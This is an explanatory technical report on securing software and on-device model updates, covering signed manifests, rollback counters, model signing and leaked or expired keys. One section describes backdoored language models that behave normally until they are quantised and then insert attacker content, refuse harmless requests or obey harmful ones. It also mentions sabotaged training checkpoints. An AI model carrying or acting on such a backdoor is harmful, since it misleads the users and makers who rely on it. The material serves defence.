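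When the camera looks for an update, it notes the time and fetches the root list, the timestamp file, the snapshot file, the targets list and the image, in that order. It checks that each signed file has enough valid signatures, that its version number is no lower than the one the camera last accepted, and that it hasn't expired. The camera also limits the size of every download so an attacker can't fill its storage with an endless file. If a check fails, the camera discards the file, reports the error and keeps running version 7. It can try again later. On most days it needs little more than the timestamp file, because an unchanged version number means there is nothing new.

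The specification lets the maker decide what a device does after a failed check. A camera could alert an operator and keep running. This is probably right for most devices, since a car, for example, shouldn't stop because its maker's server is down. The expiry check relies on the device's clock, so if an attacker can set the clock back, an expired file will look current.

*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post from the software-signing project Sigstore, describes the frequent re-signing as by far the most controversial part of the design because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. Re-signing also requires the maker to keep a signing server running for as long as the devices are in use. If that server fails for two days, every camera that checks for updates reports a possible attack. The post accepts that the protection can matter a great deal for some systems. Roadside cameras and other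 devices that nobody looks at for months are good candidates, because otherwise no one would notice that one had stopped receiving fixes.

### Three keys out of five

Any role can require signatures from several keys. In 3-of-5 signing, the company gives one key to each of five people, and its cameras accept a file only if at least three of the keys have signed it. An attacker has to obtain three keys, while the company can lose two and still sign. In general, with $n$ keys and a threshold of $t$, an attacker needs $t$ keys and the company can lose $n - t$. Requiring all five would force an attacker to steal every key, but losing one would stop all updates.

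Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least three of the five is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{5-k} \approx 0.0012,$$

or about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a company with one key. The calculation depends on the keys really being independent. If all five are on one server, a single break-in takes them all. More keys also don't help if every signer approves whatever comes off the build server without looking at it.

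The Update Framework requires the device to count each key only once toward the signature threshold, however many signatures that key has made. Otherwise, a thief with one key could meet a threshold of three by signing three times.

### Installing beside the running system

An update that overwrites the running system can leave a device unusable if the power fails halfway. Many devices therefore have two copies of their system storage, called slots. For example, a camera running version 7 from slot A writes version 8 to slot B, so an interrupted or faulty installation leaves version 7 intact.

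The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes the sequence for Android, in a version of the design that Google now labels "legacy". The phone first marks the current slot as good and the spare slot as unusable, so that it can't start from a half-written system. It then writes the new version to the spare slot piece by piece, which needs only about 100 kilobytes of temporary storage. Next it reads the whole slot back and compares its hash with the expected one, which also catches errors made by the storage chip. If the hashes match, the phone marks the spare slot as the one to start from next. Otherwise the update fails and the phone can try again, perhaps with a different package.

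The phone tries out the new software at the next restart. Secure boot checks the software as usual, and Android checks the updated storage before most services start, because a service might change stored data in a way that the old version couldn't undo. If the checks pass, the phone marks the new slot as successful. If the new version fails to start after several attempts, the bootloader goes back to the old slot, so the owner still has a working phone.

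A successful trial shows only that the system can start, run and update itself. Android treats a system as successful even if its user interface keeps crashing, because the maker can still send a fix. A camera would pass the same trial even if its new detector missed every lorry, unless the maker added a detector test that runs before confirmation.

The spare slot takes up storage. On a Google Pixel, the two-slot layout took 5,000 megabytes and a single-slot layout 4,680, according to XDA, a site for Android developers. The difference was only 320 megabytes because each of the two system partitions was half the size of the single one. Keeping a copy of the language model Gemma 4 E2B in each slot would take more than 5 gigabytes, which is a good reason to deliver such a model separately from the system.

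### A counter that only goes up

The device has to check the software's version number each time it starts, not only at download. Otherwise, someone with temporary control of Android's kernel could install an older version by hand, restart the phone and use the old version's flaws to gain permanent control, which would let them turn updates off (Android Open Source Project).

To block older versions, the device keeps a counter in storage that ordinary software can't alter unnoticed. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* requires the device to refuse any system whose number is lower than the stored one. If a camera's counter is 7, it starts version 7 or 8 but refuses version 6, even though version 6's signature is still valid. *Android Verified Boot 2.0* in the documentation for U-Boot, an open-source bootloader, describes an option that uses a trusted execution environment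 and keeps the counter in a protected part of the storage chip.

The maker has to choose when to raise the counter. If the camera raised it to 8 as soon as it installed version 8, it would refuse the copy of version 7 in the other slot, and a failed trial would leave it with nothing to start. If it never raised the counter, an attacker could bring back version 7 and the flaw in its network code. It makes sense to raise the counter after version 8 passes its trial, but the camera then can't fall back to version 7. If the new detector turns out to be worse than the old one, the company has to put the old detector in a new release, version 9. Android reduces this problem by raising the number when a release fixes a security flaw, so releases without such fixes can share a number and remain interchangeable.

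A counter also gives an attacker with the maker's signing keys a way to block repairs. They could sign a release with a very high version number, and devices that accepted it would refuse every genuine update afterwards as too old. The Update Framework handles this for its own files by having devices delete the version numbers they stored for the timestamp and snapshot roles when the root role replaces those roles' keys. A hardware counter that can never go down can't be reset this way.

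### The ASUS updates

Malware had carried a maker's valid signature before Keenadu, the backdoor in the Android tablets. In January 2019, Kaspersky found altered copies of ASUS Live Update, a program that updates firmware and drivers and comes installed on most ASUS computers. The altered copies had valid ASUS signatures, according to Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), and came from ASUS's own update servers, according to a second report, Kaspersky (2019).

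The malware compared each computer's network address with a built-in list and downloaded more code only if it found a match. Kaspersky extracted more than 600 addresses from over 200 files. On every other computer the malware did almost nothing, which helps explain why it ran undiscovered from June to November 2018. Kaspersky counted more than 57,000 of its own customers with the malware on their computers. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019), from the European Union's cybersecurity team, estimated the possible total at around 500,000, and CNCF's *ShadowHammer*, an entry in a catalogue of such attacks, estimated it at over a million.

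The attackers in the ASUS case altered a finished ASUS program from March 2015, which they could have done anywhere. They signed it with two ordinary ASUS certificates, whereas genuine copies carried a stricter type that requires special hardware. These facts suggest that they didn't compromise ASUS's build system, although people often describe the case that way. Kaspersky couldn't say for certain how the attackers signed it, but thought they had probably copied the certificates or used a computer on ASUS's network that had them. The same investigation found better evidence of compromised builds at other Asian companies, mostly video game makers. There the malware seemed to have been added when the company compiled the game, so the attackers must have had the source code or access to the build.

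With The Update Framework, the attackers would have needed the targets keys to add the altered file to the signed list, as well as a valid signature on the program. That might have stopped the ASUS attack, though nobody outside the company knows how much of its network the attackers controlled. It would not have stopped an attack on the build itself, because the company would have unknowingly listed the infected file. A maker can guard against an infected build server by building the same source code on two separate systems and comparing the hashes, but this doesn't catch malicious code in the source.

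ASUS met Kaspersky two days after the discovery and had released a fix and a diagnostic tool by late March 2019, but a month after Kaspersky's report it was still signing new software with one of the abused certificates. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the backdoor from the 2018 attack to its list of exploited flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Exploited Flaw in Asus Update Tool*. Rapid7 (2025) notes that ASUS ended support for the program in October 2021 and that no supported product is affected. Intel 471 (2026), a security company, describes attacks on developers' accounts, tools and release systems as a growing part of the threat.

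### Public logs of releases

The ASUS malware stayed hidden partly because each owner could see only their own copy of the update. A public log of releases would let outsiders compare what different devices receive. The maker adds the hash of every release to a list that anyone can read and nobody can shorten or edit, and a device installs an update only if it comes with proof that the log includes it. An attacker who wants to send a special update to 600 devices must then add its hash to the public log. The maker can notice a release it never made, and a researcher can notice an entry with no publicly available image.

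The proof uses a hash tree like the one that protects Android's storage, but it usually joins hashes in pairs. A log with 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels above the entries, so a device needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to confirm that an update is in the log. Changing or removing an old entry changes the hash at the top. The operator could still show one log to the public and a different one to the victims, so independent observers have to record the top hash and compare it with the one devices receive. Web browsers already rely on similar logs for the certificates that identify websites.

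Android has some of the parts. Google's tools let anyone download a factory image for a Pixel 3 or later phone and compute its digest, a single hash of the whole system. A phone can include the digest of its own system in its remote attestation, a report signed by protected hardware that shows a server what software the device is running (Android Open Source Project). A server with a list of digests for known releases can then spot a phone whose digest isn't on the list. Unlike a log, this method only works on phones that someone checks.

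A log only makes a release visible, so somebody still has to examine it. If an ordinary release sent to every customer contains malware, its log entry looks like any other. A log would probably have helped in the ASUS case, since Kaspersky found 230 different altered files and each would have needed its own entry. Logs work less well if every device gets a slightly different model, as in the VeilNN defence against misleading inputs. Each release to a fleet of a million cameras would then add a million entries, making a malicious one hard to spot.

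### What Uptane adds for cars

A car contains many small computers, called control units, that run parts such as the brakes, engine and cameras. The units come from different suppliers, and software that works on one can disable another. The right combination of software also differs from car to car. Uptane, a version of The Update Framework designed for cars, handles this with two sets of signed files instead of one.

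The image repository holds every approved image, and its most important keys can stay offline. The director repository decides which images a particular car should install. The director has to be online because it relies on signed reports from each control unit about its current software. An attacker who takes over the director can choose among genuine images, but can't add a new one without also having the image repository's keys.

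In Uptane's example, a supplier finishes new software for the brake unit in one carmaker's SUVs, signs the image and sends it to the carmaker. The carmaker adds it to the image repository, with a note of which other units' software it needs or conflicts with, and updates its inventory of vehicles. The director then lists the image for the cars that should have it. Each car gets the current time from a trusted source, checks the director's four signed files and the image repository's four, and confirms that both sets describe the same image. If they don't, the car installs nothing and reports an attack.

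Some control units lack the computing power to do all these checks. They verify only the director's signed list and leave the rest to a more powerful unit in the same car, so having two repositories protects them less. An attacker who controlled both the director's keys and the more powerful unit might get past their checks.

Uptane's threat model also includes attackers who read updates, which matters to a carmaker that wants to keep its driving model secret. The director can encrypt an image separately for each control unit. If a carmaker uses shared secret keys for this, Uptane recommends keeping the keys on an isolated server that can only check the signature on a unit's report and encrypt a given image for a given unit. Someone who breaks into the director then can't simply copy the keys. The encryption protects the model on its way to the car, but doesn't stop an owner from extracting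 it from the car's memory.

### What the SUIT manifest adds for small devices

Checking a signature can use a noticeable amount of energy on a battery-powered sensor. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on updates for such devices called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). Moran and colleagues noticed that nearly all updates consist of a few simple operations, such as copying data, computing a hash, comparing two values and running a program. The SUIT manifest describes the files and lists these operations in order as instructions, so one small program on the device can carry out many kinds of update.

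The device verifies the signature before it reads anything else in the manifest, which keeps an attacker's data away from the rest of its software. It then compares the manifest's sequence number with the stored one and rejects the update if the number is lower. Next it should check that the maker's identifier and the device type match its own, which stops an attacker from sending a genuine update meant for another product. Only after these checks pass, it downloads the files, installs them and checks their hashes. It checks the hashes again each time it starts. If a new version fails, the device may return to the most recent working version, though Moran and colleagues note that some protected systems should refuse to run at all.

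To save storage, the manifest can contain only the hash of a long text description, so a server can drop the text before sending the update without invalidating the signature. To save power, the bootloader can do one full signature check and then use a check that takes less computation, based on a secret key in the device. If the power fails during an update, the device must be able to resume or restart it. Files that depend on one another can also form a set that one update has to replace together, which would keep a detector compatible with its input code.

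The format has no equivalent of The Update Framework's constantly renewed timestamp file. A sequence number stops a device from accepting an older manifest, but it can't show the device that a newer one exists, so the maker has to detect freezing itself. *Secure Reporting of SUIT Update Status* (Moran and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a compact report from which a developer can reconstruct what a device did with a manifest and why. If a sensor sends no report, or reports the same old version number month after month, the maker has a reason to investigate.

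### Adoption and known flaws

The Update Framework is used in production, mainly for software on servers and developers' computers. Its GitHub page lists Cloudflare, Docker, IBM, Microsoft and Red Hat among the companies that use the design (The Update Framework). The page also describes Uptane as widely used in cars but gives no figures. Google's Fuchsia operating system uses a modified version of The Update Framework for its own updates, according to Fuchsia's *Software Update System*.

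SUIT is at an earlier stage. The group published its requirements in January 2022 as *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things (IoT)* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz). The manifest format reached its 37th draft in June 2026, and IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* lists the draft as waiting for publication because a document it refers to isn't ready. Makers can use a draft, but many will prefer to wait for the final text.

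Google's Pixel phones have had spare slots since October 2016, and Chromebooks use the same update software. The Android Open Source Project reports that in May 2017, 95% of Pixel owners had the latest security update within a month, compared with 87% of owners of Google's older Nexus phones. Pixel owners had newer phones and may have been keener to update, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the spare slot.

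Most of the published flaws are in programs that implement these designs. Several have been found in go-tuf, a version of The Update Framework written in Go. Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-29173* (2022) describes a mistake in its rollback checks that could let an attacker install old software, an attack the framework was meant to prevent. The AI vulnerability database AVID (2026) lists the same flaw because AI products may depend on such libraries for their updates.

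Three more go-tuf flaws became public in early 2026. A misconfigured or compromised repository could set the number of required signatures to zero, which turned signature checking off (NVD's *CVE-2026-23992* (2026)). A malformed file could crash the updater before it checked any signatures, so an attacker without keys could block updates (Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-23991* (2026)). The third could let someone write files where the updater shouldn't put them (Go (2026)). The developers have fixed all four flaws, but a device with the old library is exposed until it gets the fixed version, which has to come through the flawed updater.

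X41's outside audit (2022) of the main Python version of The Update Framework covered the order of the client's checks, but not the libraries the software depends on. The organisers of a car-hacking contest at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference wanted to build their challenges on Uptane but couldn't get a suitable implementation working. They used The Update Framework instead because it had several maintained implementations (Red Balloon Security's *Hacking Secure Software Update Systems at the DEF CON 32 Car Hacking*). Contestants had to get around its protections and install an older software version on a computer from a Rivian car. The organisers had set up the weaknesses themselves, so the contest is no evidence of a flaw in Rivian's own updates. They wanted to teach contestants that such a framework protects a device only if the maker uses it properly and its keys are secure.

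## Signing the model as well as the firmware

A signed update chain protects only what the maker sends through it, and many models reach the device by another route. The route determines who signs the model, when the device checks it, and whether anyone can tell which version of the model a device has.

### Models that arrive separately

Android developers can distribute models through Google Play in AI packs, which contain models but no program code. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* describes three delivery options. A pack delivered with the app arrives as an Android package, so Android checks its signature at installation. The other two options download the pack soon after installation or when the app requests it, and store it in the app's own storage, outside that check. Packs change only when the developer updates the app, but phones with different chips or amounts of memory can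 receive different models.

A system service called AICore can update Gemini Nano's weights in the background at any time, without a full system update. The phone keeps the old version for up to three days in case the new one fails, according to Google's *About Android AICore*. AICore has no direct internet access, and its downloads pass through a separate component with public source code. Google can change the list of apps and services allowed to connect to AICore only through a full system update.

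Chrome also manages its own copy of Gemini Nano. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the browser measures the speed of the computer's graphics chip and downloads a version with about 4 billion or 2 billion weights. Chrome checks for a new version whenever it starts, swaps it in without a restart, and may delete the model if the disk fills up. A web page can't detect which version of the model it is using.

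Chrome's model appears on the browser's list of components in *Nano not downloading* (2025), a thread in a Google discussion group. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, delivers components as signed archives. The model is therefore probably signed when it arrives, but this doesn't show whether Chrome checks the file again before each use.

Apple downloads new Apple Intelligence models and removes old ones during and shortly after a software update, so the system and its models may arrive separately. Apple's *Background assets* describes a hosting service that lets other developers replace an app's files without releasing a new version of the app, and gives on-device models as an example. Apple reviews the files first.

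Some products also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a larger model for one task. Chrome's adapters fit only one version of the main model, so updating that model requires new adapters. Apple has stopped supporting developers' adapters for its built-in model. In *Adapter Problem*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer said the change took effect with version 27 of Apple's operating systems and suggested that developers supply their own complete models instead.

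Two phones with the same firmware may have different models. To know whether a model fix has arrived, a maker needs each device to report the model's version or hash as well as the firmware's.

### What a model signature covers

Developers often start from a model they download from a public repository, such as Hugging Face, Kaggle or NVIDIA's NGC Catalog. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard way to sign such models in June 2025.

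A downloaded model is usually a folder. Besides the weights, it may contain a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the word fragments the model reads. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes one signature for the whole folder. The signing program hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change. The recipient's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature. Verification therefore fails if the weights or the tokenizer have changed, but it doesn't detect changes to the app's own input code.

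The signer can use a company certificate, a self-signed certificate or a plain key pair. OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate linked to the signer's account, so the signer has no long-lived key to protect. In each case, a valid signature shows that whoever controls that key or account approved these exact files.

Signing a model helps only if the recipient knows whose signature to expect. In the OpenSSF podcast interview *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group's AI work, says that several Hugging Face accounts offer copies of Meta's Llama models. One account is Meta's, and others belong to security researchers who want to show that a familiar name proves nothing. A stranger could validly sign an altered copy, as with a copied banking app.

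The signature file contains the list of hashes, the signature and an optional section for notes. It has no version counter or expiry date, so an old model with a known flaw still passes verification. A device maker can address this by listing the model in the update manifest of a system such as The Update Framework, which rejects old versions.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the model behaves safely. Maruseac points out that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious. He mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy from partway through training. Training resumed from the altered copy and produced a less accurate model. If the company had signed the finished model, the signature would still have been valid.

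### Who signs and who checks

Several large publishers now sign their models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025 and marks them with a badge. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models on Hugging Face. Kaggle has worked with OpenSSF on signing models automatically during upload with the uploader's identity, after which the repository checks the signature. OpenSSF first described this as a prototype, but by July 2026 Maruseac was describing it as working. Signing at upload makes later changes detectable, but it does not protect against someone who has taken over the uploader's account.

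Signature checking has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how models reach servers, reports that signature checks are still manual when a server downloads a model. It mentions one Red Hat product that can check a model automatically before a server runs it. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and other widely used AI software will eventually refuse to load a model with an invalid signature, but he described this in July 2026 as a possible future.

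These efforts mostly serve developers and server operators. They can help a phone or camera maker confirm that it started from the right model, but they don't protect the copy on a customer's device unless the maker also adds a check there.

### A hash tree for the weights

Large models are slow to check because, with a single hash for the whole file, the device must read every byte before it can trust any of them. Android Authority reports that Chrome's models take up about 4 gigabytes. If a device can hash 1 GiB a second, checking a 4 GiB model takes four seconds, which is a long wait every time someone opens a feature.

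A hash tree, like the one that protects Android's system storage, lets the device check one part at a time. If the maker divides the 4 GiB file into blocks of 1 MiB, there are 4,096 blocks. Since 4,096 is 2¹², joining their hashes in pairs takes 12 rounds to reach the single hash that the maker signs:

$$4{,}096 \rightarrow 2{,}048 \rightarrow 1{,}024 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow 2 \rightarrow 1$$

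To check one block, the device hashes it, combines the result with the neighbouring hash, and repeats this up the tree. It needs one stored 32-byte hash for each of the 12 levels, or 384 bytes in total. At the same speed, the check takes about a millisecond. If the final result matches the signed hash, the block is genuine.

The complete tree has 8,191 hashes and takes up about 256 KiB, a tiny fraction of the model. Smaller blocks would let the device check smaller pieces but would make the tree larger. With Android's 4 KiB blocks, a tree of this kind for the same model would take up 64 MiB.

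Trees can also speed up checks after an update. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes using them to recheck only the parts of a model that changed. If a fix altered 40 of the 4,096 blocks, the device would hash 40 MiB of weights and recompute at most 480 hashes further up the tree. But a tree saves little when weights change throughout the file, as they often do after retraining. Google gives such widespread changes as the reason Chrome downloads the whole model for every update.

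### Checks at download, at loading and during use

Checking a model when it arrives detects files that were damaged or replaced in transit. This check takes the least computation because it runs only once, but it can't detect later changes to the file. It may be enough if the device keeps the model in storage that ordinary software can't modify.

A check each time the inference engine loads the model catches changes made in storage since the download, including a backdoored replacement like those in the DeepPayload study. The engine should check the same copy it is about to use, because if it checks the file and then reads it again from storage, someone could change the file in between.

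Some models, such as Apple's larger phone model, are too large to load all at once. A hash tree suits them because the device can check each block as it reads it, as Android does with its system files. None of these checks detects changes to weights already in memory, which protected memory has to guard against.

If an ordinary app performs the signature check, someone who can alter the app can remove the check. It is harder to remove from an operating system that secure boot protects. The maker also has to decide what happens when a check fails. A photo app can turn off one feature, but a car that refuses to load its pedestrian detector needs a second copy or a safe way to stop.

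### When the signed model isn't the one that runs

A signature covers only the exact files the publisher signed. Converting or quantising a model produces a new file with a new hash, so the original signature doesn't cover it. A maker that converts the model itself can sign the result. The problem is greater when someone else converts it, as often happens with language models that people run on their own computers.

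*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion to GGUF and get exactly the same file. The original weights and other source data appeared to be available for 148 of them (74.7%), but no repository recorded how its publisher had built the conversion software, and the format has no field for this.

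The missing details can change the result. When multiplying two numbers and adding a third, some software rounds after each step and some rounds only at the end. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 before subtracting gives 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. Such differences can lead the converter to choose a slightly different scale for a group of weights, which changes the stored numbers.

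Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantised files from four repositories. Using only the models' description pages, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files. After they added the missing software setting and the exact format for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight bit for bit on a standard PC processor and five on an Arm processor. The setting that made most files match had no measurable effect on the quality of the model they tested.

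Some conversions also use calibration data, which measures which weights matter most for sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed these measurements for one model from the same text, and none of the 186 sets matched the publisher's exactly. Converting the model with their own measurements changed 141 of the 335 parts of the result. They conclude that publishers should release the calibration file itself and include its hash in a signed record.

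Signing the converted file would show who made it, but not that it came from the signed original, because a dishonest converter can sign an altered model. Liu and Tsai therefore propose that the converter also sign a list of everything that went into the conversion. Other people could then repeat the conversion and publish whether their results match. This already works for ordinary software. Outsiders can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, and get identical files.

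The 0 out of 198 result measures what publishers disclose, and the study didn't look for altered models. The study also covers one format and a selection of popular repositories, so it doesn't describe phones or cars in general. A device maker faces the same problem if it downloads a ready-made quantised model from a stranger. It can avoid much of the risk by quantising the signed original in-house. OpenSSF is working on a second version of its standard that could include a signed statement that one model is a quantised version of another.

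### Models that misbehave once quantised

Quantising a model can make it harmful even if the person doing the conversion is honest. Many different weights round to the same stored number, so a model and its quantised copy can behave differently. An attacker can use this to build a model that passes tests in its original form and misbehaves after quantisation. The attacker then only has to publish the model and wait for others to convert it.

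*AGENTQ* (2026) traces this line of research on language models to work by Egashira and colleagues in 2024. Other researchers have since extended it to common inference software and to models that process images. According to *ReQOR* (2026), the quantised model may insert the attacker's chosen content into its answers, refuse harmless requests, or comply with harmful requests that the original refused.

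*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports an experiment on small images in which an attacker's backdoor worked 14.8% of the time in the original model and more than 90% of the time after 8-bit quantisation. The original model classified about 83% of ordinary images correctly, the same as a comparison model whose backdoor also worked before quantisation.

Repeating the conversion doesn't expose this attack. Liu and Tsai point out that the converter works correctly, so an outsider who reruns it gets the same harmful file. The attack isn't always easy to carry out, though. Their preliminary attempt to run one published version on a small language model failed.

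The obvious defence is to test the file that will run on the device as well as the original. If a model starts refusing harmless requests after quantisation, ordinary tests on the quantised copy have a good chance of revealing it. They are less likely to find a behaviour that also requires a particular object to be in the picture. If a fleet has 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions, the maker has to test each one, because a clean result for one doesn't show that the others are safe.

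Researchers are also trying to repair such models without knowing what the attacker planted. *ReQOR* uses the original model as a guide to acceptable behaviour, because the original still works normally. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) measures how quantisation shifts the weights and adjusts the original to counteract the harmful part of that shift. Both methods need the unquantised model, so a phone that receives only the quantised file can't use them, and the maker has to repair the model before release.

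### Checking a device before releasing the model

A maker can also withhold the model, or its decryption key, until the device passes remote attestation, in which it provides a signed report on its software. The report relies on a running record of what the device has loaded.

The device starts with a fixed value in protected hardware. Before each piece of software runs, the device computes its hash $h$ and combines it with the current value $r$:

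$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, h)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two values. Software can add to this record but can't set it to a value of its choice, and only a restart clears it. The final value therefore depends on which software ran and in what order. The device can add the model's hash in the same way.

When the device asks for the model, the server sends it a random number. The protected hardware returns a report containing that number and the final value, signed with a key that should never leave the chip. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report. If the signature is valid and the value matches an approved one, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that device can read.

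Microsoft's September 2026 post *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* recommends checking both the machine and its components, because an approved machine can load a poisoned model and a compromised machine can run a genuine one. Microsoft would also require evidence about the system that built the model, because a signature alone may not show whether that system met the maker's rules.

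The post treats permission to use the model as a lease. A device has to keep supplying fresh evidence, and it loses access if its software no longer matches the approved state. With a 24-hour lease, a camera stolen from a pole would lose access within a day unless it could renew. It might still renew if the thief kept it connected and left the software alone. Microsoft says physical protection has to cover what these measurements can't detect. Ending the lease can't recover weights that someone has already copied.

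Attestation fails if the signing key leaves the protected hardware, because anyone with the key could sign a report claiming the device runs software that it doesn't. The researchers who opened Tesla's driving computer extracted its identity key.

Leases are difficult to use on devices that are often offline. A car might spend a week without a connection, and losing its pedestrian detector would be more dangerous than running it on an expired lease. Microsoft recommends that disconnected devices keep checking locally, and that they delay or recheck risky operations when the hardware can't supply good enough evidence. Such delays would work for a factory's overnight report but not for a car that has to brake. Microsoft's post gives design advice and reports no tests or deployments.

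Microsoft also recommends limiting what an approved model can do, because a genuine model on a genuine machine can still follow a misleading instruction. An ordinary program outside the model would check each proposed action against fixed rules. For the robot arms in the tests with printed notes, the rules might limit the arm's speed, the area it can reach and the objects it may pick up. Actions with serious or irreversible consequences would need separate approval or a physical safety device. The rules can't catch every mistake, since an arm allowed to move fruit could still put it in the wrong basket.

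## Signing keys that leak, expire or become breakable

Secure boot, signed manifests and attestation all rely on signing keys, and some of those keys must last as long as the devices that trust them, which can be 15 years for a car or a roadside camera. In that time, someone may steal a private key, a certificate may expire, or better mathematics and faster computers may let an outsider derive the private key from the public one. Leaks and expiry have already affected commercial products on a large scale.

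### A key that nobody can change

The factory usually fixes the root of trust in the chip by burning tiny fuses. An intruder with full administrator rights can rewrite everything in storage but can't restore a burnt fuse, so they can't make the device accept a key of their own. The maker can't change the fuses either. Anyone who steals the matching private key can sign a bootloader that every device with those fuses will run, and no update can make the hardware reject it.

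According to Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, this is why current devices are still vulnerable to a years-old leak of keys for Boot Guard, Intel's system for checking a PC's firmware before it runs. Those machines will stay exposed until their owners scrap them.

Some chips limit the damage from a leaked key by holding the hashes of several keys, with a separate fuse to cancel each one. If the first key leaks, the maker signs the next release with the second key, and installing that release burns the first key's fuse. This works only a few times, and only if the maker stored the private keys in different places. A device that misses the release continues to accept the stolen key.

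Most makers therefore use the hardware key as rarely as they can. They use it to sign the bootloader and a list of other keys, which they use for everyday signing and keep in storage that an update can change.

### How an old key vouches for a new one

To replace one of those other keys, the maker creates a new pair and uses the old private key to sign a statement naming the new public key. The device checks the signature with the old public key, which it already trusts, then stores the new key and accepts only that one from then on. The Update Framework also requires a signature made with the new private key, which proves that the maker has it.

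A device that spent three years in a drawer may have missed several key replacements. Suppose it holds version 3 of the key list and the maker is now on version 6. The device lacks the keys that signed version 6, so it has to fetch versions 4, 5 and 6 in order and check each with the keys from the one before. The maker must therefore keep every old list on its servers. Without them, the device rejects all new updates, and somebody has to install the new key by hand.

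The procedure is weakest after a theft, because the thief also has the old key and can sign a statement naming a key of their own. Each device then accepts whichever statement reaches it first. If signatures from several people's keys are required, as in 3-of-5 signing, a thief needs more than one key.

### PKfail

Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes the hierarchy of keys in Windows PCs and in many cash machines, servers and medical devices built like them. The Platform Key at the top usually belongs to the hardware maker. Holders of the Key Enrollment Keys below it can change two lists, one of software that may run at start-up and one of software that may not. These keys are in rewritable storage, not in fuses.

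American Megatrends (AMI) supplies firmware that many hardware makers build on, and its code included a sample Platform Key for testing. The key's certificate was named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". Makers should have replaced the key with their own before selling products, but many did not. In July 2024 Binarly disclosed that hundreds of products still had an AMI test key and that the private half of one such key had leaked. Binarly called the flaw PKfail.

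The problem had gone unnoticed for 12 years. Candid.Technology reported that the first affected firmware dated from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024, with 22 different test keys in almost 900 devices. Two months later, the site reported that the number of affected models had risen from 513 to 972, although 513 doesn't match its earlier figure of almost 900. The leak also took time to be discovered. TechSpot reported that Binarly found the leaked key in January 2023.

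Binarly then let anyone upload firmware for checking. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reported test keys in 791 of 10,095 images, or 7.8% (Binarly gives 8.5% because it divides by the safe images alone). People chose what to upload, so the percentage is a poor guide to how common the keys are across all devices in use. The affected products included games consoles, payment terminals, cash machines, medical devices and voting machines. The most common key, found in 230 images, was the one someone had accidentally published on GitHub, which put those devices at immediate risk.

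To use a leaked Platform Key, an attacker needs administrator rights on the device or physical access to it. They can then change the two lists so that malware runs before the operating system and survives its reinstallation. Binarly demonstrated this, and Pagani's review mentions no case of criminals doing it.

Makers could repair PKfail because the key was not stored in fuses. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, told owners to install new firmware from their supplier and pointed them to a tool that replaces the Platform Key. A cash machine's owner has to know about the problem before doing either. Makers could have avoided PKfail by searching each release for the words "DO NOT TRUST" before signing it.

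Expiry dates didn't keep the test keys out of use. Another firmware supplier, Insyde, created one of them in 2011, with a certificate that expired in November 2012. Pagani found the key in firmware that also contained a certificate from 2024, a strong sign that makers were still selling devices with it. PC firmware generally ignores certificate dates when it checks signatures at start-up, partly because a device that has just powered on may not have the correct time.

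### The Chromecast certificate

Where software does enforce expiry dates, a forgotten renewal can disable a whole product line overnight. Before a phone plays video on a television through Google's Chromecast, it checks that the device is genuine, using a Google certificate valid for ten years. According to Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos*, that certificate expired on 9 March 2025, and nobody at Google seems to have renewed it. Phones then treated second-generation Chromecasts as untrusted and refused to use them, although the hardware had not failed.

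Many owners tried a factory reset, which made things worse because, as Google warned, a reset device might not complete its set-up again. Google acknowledged the fault on its support forum, Google Nest Community (2025), in a post dated 10 March that it was still editing on 20 March. CyberInsider reported that Google sent the fix to the second-generation model and Chromecast Audio over several days, and that only connected devices could receive it. Updates still worked because phones checked the expired certificate, but the Chromecast didn't need it to install software. If updates had depended on the same certificate, Google might have had no way to send the fix.

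### Microsoft's 2011 certificates

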